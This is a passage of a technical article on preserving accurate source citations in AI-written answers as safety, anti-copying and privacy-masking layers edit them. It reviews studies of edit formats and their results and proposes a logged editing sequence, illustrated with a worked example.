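An identifier shows where a claim came from, but not what happened to it on the way to the answer. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GenerationPrograms*, describe a system that records this too. A language model first writes a small program for each sentence of the answer. The program names the source sentences to use and the operations to perform on them, which can be paraphrasing, compressing, fusing several sentences into one, or extracting a sentence as it is. For the example, a program might look like this:

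> fusion(compression(Source A, sentence 1), Source B, sentence 1)

The system then runs the program, using a language model for each operation. The source sentences named in the program become the citations, so every output sentence has at least one.

Wan and colleagues compared this with asking the same model, GPT-4o, to write an answer and its citations together. The table shows results for two sets of questions. Citation quality is an F1 score from 0 to 100 that measures whether the cited documents support the answer.

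| | Citation quality | Sentences without a citation | Match with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, written together | 62.7 | 25.8% | 44.0 |
| ASQA, GenerationPrograms | 87.1 | 0% | 41.0 |
| LFQA, written together | 55.4 | 40.0% | 39.4 |
| LFQA, GenerationPrograms | 94.4 | 0% | 32.3 |

The citations improved a lot, but the answers got somewhat worse. The last column measures shared wording on LFQA, which penalizes good answers that are worded differently. Wan and colleagues found a smaller drop when people judged the answers. LFQA also has only 45 questions.

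The record makes it possible to check each step separately. A step's inputs should entail its output, and they did for 85.8% of steps on ASQA and 95.5% on LFQA. When a step failed, the system generated five new versions of that step alone and kept the first that passed. This raised the score for citing individual source sentences from 79.4 to 83.4 on ASQA and from 82.8 to 85.5 on LFQA.

A rewriting layer could add its own edits to the same record. If the final answer lacked the word "may", a developer could search the record for the step that removed it. Microsoft's VeriTrail, described earlier, automates this kind of search. The final text still needs to be compared with the source, because small changes can add up over several steps.

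GenerationPrograms can also work backwards from an existing text by writing a program that could have produced it. On LFQA, this scored 47.4 F1 at identifying the right source sentences, compared with 7.8 for asking a model for citations. But the reconstructed program shows only one way to get from the sources to the text, and the original model may have done it differently.

A simpler record labels how each answer sentence relates to its source. In *GenProve* (2026), the model marks each link as a quotation, a compression or an inference. A checker could use the labels to examine inferences more closely. However, the quotation label also covers close paraphrases, so a rewriting layer can't use it to identify which sentences must stay word for word.

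### How much text one identifier should cover

Short spans are quick for people to check but may be harder for models to cite. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models long documents divided into numbered blocks and asked 585 questions about them. The block size ranged from 1 to 32 sentences, but the models always received the whole document. Two large blocks contain more text than two sentences, so the researchers compared only statements whose citations covered similar amounts of text.

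Citation quality was lowest with blocks of one or two sentences and usually peaked at four to eight, about the length of a paragraph. It leveled off or fell with longer blocks. For statements by Llama 3.3 70B that cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, the F1 score was 0.372 with single sentences and 0.667 with blocks of eight. Answer correctness hardly changed.

One reason may be that evidence often runs across several sentences. In one example, a sentence names Alberic III, and the sentences after it describe a family relationship without repeating the name. The model cited only the sentence with the name, which didn't support its claim. Citing the whole paragraph would have included all the evidence. Wang and colleagues also suggest that models often find the right part of a document but miss the exact sentence, an error that larger blocks hide. But very large blocks contain so much irrelevant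 text that models start to miss evidence.

The scoring explains some of the difference. A block counts as a correct citation if any part of it is relevant, so an unnecessary sentence lowers the score when it is cited by itself but not when it is part of a relevant paragraph. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this favors larger blocks, but reply that a model able to pinpoint evidence would have cited only the sentence it needed.

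In response to this finding, Guan argues that a claim in CAMS is small but complete, because the extraction step restores missing names, times and places. The model that writes the summary also works from these claims, so it doesn't have to pick sentences out of a long document. The argument is plausible, but Guan didn't test CAMS with units of different sizes.

The quotation that the reader sees can be unclear even when the stored claim is complete. For example, "It stopped using the drug in June" doesn't identify the hospital. The students' 89% support rate, based on the cited text alone, suggests that most of CAMS's quotations are clear enough. Even so, an application could use the short quotation for automatic checks and show the reader the paragraph around it, with the quotation highlighted.

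### What readers do with detailed links

Linking a claim to a specific source passage seems to help readers even when the passage doesn't support the claim, because they can see the mismatch. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) gave people medical notes with AI-written summaries. Pointing at a phrase in a summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. On questions about summaries that contained errors, the links raised the share of correct answers from 12.5% to 70%. A model had created the links after writing the summaries, and in a separate check, 129 of 159 such links were completely correct.

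In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had less success at changing what readers did. They asked 26 NASA researchers to improve two AI-written texts about papers on Mars exploration, using a chatbot that answered questions about the papers. In one task, PaperTrail split the chatbot's answers into claims, linked them to matching claims and evidence in the papers, and listed relevant claims that the answers had left out. In the other, the researchers had ordinary links to source passages.

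| Measure | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI's draft (1 means no changes) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The researchers trusted the model less with PaperTrail but didn't edit its text significantly more. Many blamed a lack of time. They had about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the screen cluttered.

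The amount of editing is also an imperfect measure of checking, since someone who checked the draft and found it correct would leave it alone. The links were attached to the chatbot's answers, not to the draft, so the researchers had to ask the chatbot questions before they could use the links to check the draft.

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found better results with a narrower task. Fifteen people with experience reading research had 10 minutes to review the evidence for one claim, then rewrote the claim from memory. They used an interface that sorted excerpts into supporting and contradicting evidence in one condition, and a chatbot that answered questions about the papers in the other. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 with the sorted excerpts and 2.87 with the chatbot.

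The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the readers who benefited had a specific question or claim to check, with the evidence already beside it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing simple source links by default and opening the detailed view for complex or disputed questions. An identifier table would allow this because the same stored record can produce either a plain link or the full quotation.

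## Limiting edits and ordering the layers

A source identifier helps only if later layers keep it beside the right claim. The most direct way to protect it is to let each layer replace only the words it has a reason to change, instead of rewriting the whole answer. The order of the layers also matters because one layer can undo another's work. For example, a repair that restores a source's wording can bring back a name that an earlier layer masked.

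### Editing by exact replacement

Shi and Li (2026), in *MemMend*, describe a system that corrects answers to questions about long conversations, using the original messages as sources. A simple rule picks out answers that say the information is missing, answers to questions that ask for a list, and answers of more than 20 words. Each of these goes through four steps:

1. A language model receives the question, the answer and the original messages, and chooses whether to keep the answer or edit it.
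2. To edit, it names one to three pieces of the answer, a replacement for each, the kind of error, and the locations of up to 12 source passages.
3. A program checks the proposal. Each piece must occur exactly once in the answer, the pieces can't overlap, and every location must lead to a real message.
4. If the proposal passes, the program makes the replacements and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. If it fails, the model gets one more attempt, after which the system keeps the old answer.

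The rule that each piece must occur only once prevents edits in the wrong place. In the invented answer, "the drug" occurs twice, so an editor would have to name a longer piece, such as "that the drug", to change the first mention. The program also allows at most six new words when an edit adds a missing qualifier, and at most four when it corrects the speaker.

None of these rules checks what an edit means. Suppose the editor replaced "may have contributed" with "contributed", labeled the edit as correcting a wrong fact, and gave the location of Lopez's sentence in Source A. The program would accept the edit because the replaced words occur once and the location exists. Shi and Li acknowledge that a valid location doesn't show that the source supports the new words.

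*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) adds a basic content check to a system that edits scientific papers. The model can replace up to 40 consecutive lines, and a program undoes any edit that cites an unknown work, contains a number missing from the experiment's log, or stops the document from compiling. In a cited answer, a similar check would catch "three of the 41 deaths" if no source contained the number three. But it would accept a sentence that swapped two real numbers, because both appear in the sources.

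The edit format also has to allow deletion. When Yang had a language model propose edits to 192 faulty documents, the program accepted only 75% at first, mainly because the model tried to delete lines by replacing them with nothing, which the format didn't permit. Safety layers often need to delete text, so they would run into this problem quickly.

### Small edits compared with whole rewrites

Shi and Li separately tested the effects of having the editor make small replacements instead of rewriting the whole answer, and of requiring it to give source locations. They used 1,986 questions about ten conversations. All four versions of the editor started from the same answers, had the same messages, and could change the same 886 answers.

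| Editor | Source locations | Word overlap with the correct answer (F1) | Model judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits | Required | 66.86 | 88.03 |
| Small edits | Not required | 67.00 | 88.12 |
| Whole rewrite | Required | 66.00 | 88.25 |
| Whole rewrite | Not required | 66.22 | 88.42 |

Small edits scored 0.82 F1 points higher than rewrites on average, with a 95% range of 0.39 to 1.24. Judge ratings of accuracy, relevance and completeness slightly favored the rewrites, but that difference may be due to chance. F1 penalizes extra words, so some of the gain may come from shorter answers rather than more accurate ones. The small-edit versions had both different instructions and the limits on added words, so the comparison can't show which helped.

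Requiring source locations did not clearly improve quality. F1 was 0.18 points lower with the requirement. In a separate check of 250 questions, a model judge found unsupported additions in 1.2% to 1.8% of answers from each version, and the requirement made no clear difference. The locations still help anyone who wants to inspect an edit.

Shi and Li tested question answering over conversations, not safety rewriting, and didn't score citations in the answers. Their editor was also meant to fix mistakes, whereas a safety or anti-copying layer often changes text that was correct. A second experiment may be more relevant to such layers because it counted how many correct answers each method made wrong. On 451 questions about records of past computer tasks, a general request to revise the answer corrected 3 wrong answers and made 34 right ones wrong. Small edits, offered for every question, corrected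 3 and made 1 wrong.

Giving a model editing tools doesn't guarantee small edits. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had models change a document and then reverse the change, ten times in a row. By the end, three of the strongest models at the time had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Four models also worked with tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and scored about 6 points lower than without them. They tended to write out files instead of making targeted changes with code. The tasks, such as splitting a financial ledger into several files and merging it again, were much bigger than a typical layer's, so the 25% doesn't apply to cited answers. But the result is a good reason to have a program enforce the limits.

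### What a small edit can leave out of date

A correct local edit can make another sentence wrong. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) gives the example of a paper whose dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80. The number is easy to change, but the paper also calls the dataset "neither tiny nor sprawling" and mentions "a few hundred items", phrases that no longer fit.

Kruthof tested five editing systems on synthetic research papers. The systems updated nearly all the sentences that repeated a changed number or described it with a standard label such as "medium-scale". In the 461 hardest cases, where the wording was less direct, they made between 14.8% and 70.5% of the required updates. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, and a few of the updates it was counted as missing were in sentences it had correctly deleted. Asking it to plan its edits first lowered its score to 55.5%. Newer models may do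 better.

The same thing can happen in a short answer. Suppose a corrector changes "June" to "August" in the sentence about the hospital, but a later sentence says the hospital acted "before the July inspection". The later sentence is now wrong, although no layer edited it and its citation is still in place. A check limited to edited sentences would miss this error.

Sometimes so much has changed that writing a new answer works better than repairing the old one. In *Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026), small models wrote summaries from the first half of a text and then updated them using the whole text. On news timelines, where later reports often overturned earlier ones, new summaries scored 0.86 out of 1 for agreement with the source, compared with 0.69 for locally repaired ones. On everyday dialogues, where the first draft was mostly still right, local repair scored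 higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.83. Repairing only the quarter of dialogue summaries that looked most likely to contain errors worked better than repairing all of them.

Shi and Li also found a case in which small edits did worse. On 200 questions about the lives of fictional characters, MemMend scored 22.0% for completeness, compared with 30.5% for repeated free revision. If a layer has to change most of an answer, it is probably better to send the question back to the main model, which can write a new answer with new citations.

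### Masking the sources or masking the answer

A system can mask names in its documents before the main model reads them, or mask the finished answer. AWS has published designs for both. In the first, one program replaces names in the documents with labels such as [NAME], and a second scans for anything the first missed. Documents with serious findings go to a person for review, and the rest go into the search index. The second design masks the answer according to the reader's role, as described earlier.

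| | Masking the sources first | Masking the answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Main model and search index | Don't receive the detected names | Receive all the names |
| Questions about a named person | Search may not find the right document | Search works normally |
| Passage shown beside the answer | Matches the masked answer | Reveals the name unless the application masks it too |
| Readers with different permissions | Need separate masked collections | Can get different versions of one answer |
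| Errors in a name | A checker needs the original document to find them | A checker can compare the names before masking |
| Citation positions | Masking doesn't shift them | Masking shifts them |

Bodea and colleagues tested masking names (replacing them with labels) both before and after summarizing. The shared-wording score was 0.89 to 0.94 when they masked the finished summaries, but 0.33 to 0.51 when they masked the source documents. This gap exaggerates the loss in quality, because masking a finished summary changes only a few words, while masking the documents makes the model write a new summary that can be just as good in different words. The two orders scored close to each other on similarity of meaning, and masking the sources did slightly better for news articles.

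They conclude that masking the answer keeps more of the content but protects privacy less than masking the sources. Their figures are more mixed. Deleting names protected privacy better in the sources. Invented replacements protected it better in the answers, as did labels for two of the three collections. These scores cover only what the answers reveal. If the company that runs the main model must not receive the names, masking the answer comes too late.

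A system can also mask only some names in the sources. *Not All Entities are Created Equal (2026)* describes a method that prioritizes masking names with a high privacy risk and little value for search. The paper reports privacy comparable to masking everything, with 9% to 60% better retrieval recall. For cited answers, a developer could mask patients' names in the sources but wait to decide whether to mask authors' names until the answer stage, when the reader is known.

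### Citing before or after the last edit

If the main model attaches citations before the layers run, they show which sources it originally chose, but the layers can lose or move them. Attaching citations after the last edit puts them in the right place, but if an edit has removed "may" from a claim, the system can end up citing the campaign group's leaflet for it, as in the earlier example.

A developer can avoid both losses because choosing a source and placing a link are separate tasks. The system can choose the source before the edits, using the identifier table described earlier, and calculate the link's position after the text is final.

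### A proposed sequence

The following sequence puts these ideas together. It is a reasoned proposal, and there appears to be no published test of the whole sequence.

1. Save the original answer, the identifier table and the exact source passages.
2. Replace each citation with a short marker. Have a program reject any edit that deletes, copies or changes a marker.
3. Run the safety and anti-copying layers, using exact replacements.
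4. Log each edit with its layer, its reason, and the old and new words with their positions.
5. Compare each changed claim, and any sentence that depends on it, with the original source passage.
6. Repair the claims that fail, then run the safety and anti-copying tests again. Stop after a fixed number of rounds.
7. Mask names and other personal details, log these edits too, and check the masked claims.
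8. Calculate the link positions from the finished text and turn the markers into links.
9. Show the reader where the system has withheld something.

Masking comes late because a repair can copy a name from the source into the answer. But this order exposes the names to the earlier layers. If another company runs those layers, the system should first replace the names with numbered labels and not share the list of real names with that company. It then needs to mask the answer again after any repair.

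Having a program find the positions for the log is safer than asking a model for them. *MOSCOPT (2026)* describes a system for improving AI agents that does this by searching for the words the model named. The system also records whether the program applied each edit, skipped it or ran into an error. Because every edit can move the text after it, each log entry also has to identify which version of the answer its positions refer to. Like the identifier table, the log contains words that the layers removed, so it needs the same protection as the original answer.

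The check in step 5 takes time and will reject some good edits. Shi and Li compared MemMend with a longer process in which a model verified proposed changes. The longer process scored slightly lower (66.35 F1 compared with 67.17) and made more than twice as many revision calls. In one case, it rejected a change from the vague answer "Nature" to the more specific "Sunsets", which MemMend accepted. A developer could save time by checking only the claims that an edit affects, then use the paired test to see whether the check prevents more damage than it causes.

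### When a changed claim fails the check

The best repair is to restore the original wording, if the rule behind the edit permits it. For example, if a rewriter drops "may" while removing an insult, restoring "may" breaks no rule, because removing the insult didn't require dropping that word.

If the filter flagged the original wording itself, the system can weaken the claim by leaving out a detail. "A report says that the drug may have contributed to some of the deaths" is less informative than the original, but Source A supports it. The system shouldn't weaken a claim by adding a "may" that the source doesn't have, even though the weaker claim would pass an entailment check.

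If neither repair works, the system should remove the claim together with its citation, because a citation left behind would appear to support the sentence before it. Removal can also change the balance of an answer. If the answer includes both Lopez's cautious statement and the leaflet's definite one, removing only Lopez's leaves the reader with the stronger claim and no sign that anyone was less sure. In that case, the system should remove both statements or tell the reader that it has withheld a more cautious source.

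### Marking what the system withheld

Governments have long experience of showing readers that part of a document is missing. The US Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to indicate how much they deleted and which exemption applies, at the place of the deletion if technically feasible. The Department of Justice's *Segregating and Marking Documents for Release* tells agencies not to "white out" text, because a reader may not notice the gap. They can black out the text or mark the deletion with brackets instead.

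A short note such as "name hidden for privacy" can show why a name is missing, which the label {NAME} doesn't. Unlike "somebody wrote", the note also shows that the system has the name.

The law makes an exception when the mark itself would do harm, for instance by interfering with a police investigation. The same applies to AI answers, since a note that says "details of a police investigation withheld" reveals that there is an investigation. A general statement that the answer may be incomplete is safer in such cases.

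### The example from start to finish

Suppose Source A is on the list of protected texts, with a limit of 50 copied characters, and a privacy rule hides the names of hospital staff, including Lopez. The answer enters the sequence with its markers:

> Maria Lopez wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths. (g1) The hospital stopped using the drug in June. (g2)

The first sentence copies 77 characters from Source A. The anti-copying layer replaces "may have contributed to" with "played a part in", which cuts the longest copied passage to 32 characters. The new sentence passes the copying test but fails the support check because it omits "may".

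Restoring the original words would bring back all 77 copied characters, so the repair restores only "may have". The sentence now says the drug "may have played a part in" the deaths, and its longest copied passage is 41 characters. Both tests pass, and the system then masks the name. Each log row gives positions in the answer just before and just after its edit, not counting the markers.

| Layer | Old words | New words | Change in length |
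|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-copying | "may have contributed to", 32 to 55 | "played a part in", 32 to 48 | −7 |
| Repair | "played", 32 to 38 | "may have played", 32 to 47 | +9 |
| Masking | "Maria Lopez", 0 to 11 | "{NAME}", 0 to 6 | −5 |

The reader gets this answer:

> {NAME} wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths. (Source A) The hospital stopped using the drug in June. (Source B)
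>
> One name is hidden for privacy.

The three edits shorten the text by 3 characters in total, so the sentence about the hospital moves from positions 78–122 to 75–119. The program calculates these positions from the finished text, and the total in the log can be used to check them. No layer edited the second sentence, but the system still checks that the sentence before it makes clear what "the drug" refers to.

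### When the reader can't see the source

In the example, the link to Source A still reveals Lopez's name. The application could link to a masked copy of the passage instead.

If the reader can't see even a masked passage, the citation can describe the document, for example as "internal hospital report, open to medical staff". A public document that supports the same claim would be better, as long as the system presents it as separate support and not as the claim's origin. If the document's existence is secret, the system should remove the claim, because the reader couldn't judge it.

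A trusted program or person with access to the report can help. A program can confirm that the passage exists, that it hasn't changed since the system saved it, and that the name behind {NAME} matches the one in the source. A person or a language model has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, and either can be wrong. The checker can't confirm from the passage alone that Lopez was right.

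The reader has to trust that the checker's judgement is right, that the hidden words don't change the meaning, that the unnamed author was in a position to know, and that the system didn't leave out conflicting documents.

US courts face a similar problem when an agency withholds a document and the requester objects. The agency can provide a list called a Vaughn index, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes as linking each withheld portion to the reason for withholding it. Alternatively, a judge can read the document in private. The legal research site LLRX points out that the requester then has no chance to challenge the deletions, because they don't know the agency's reasons.

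An AI system could offer something similar to both by listing the reason for each hidden item and letting the reader ask someone outside the company to compare the claim with the full source. Such a review can lead to more disclosure. In a 2012 case that the Department of Justice summarizes, a magistrate judge read withheld documents in private and found that some should be disclosed, and the district judge accepted that finding with one modification.
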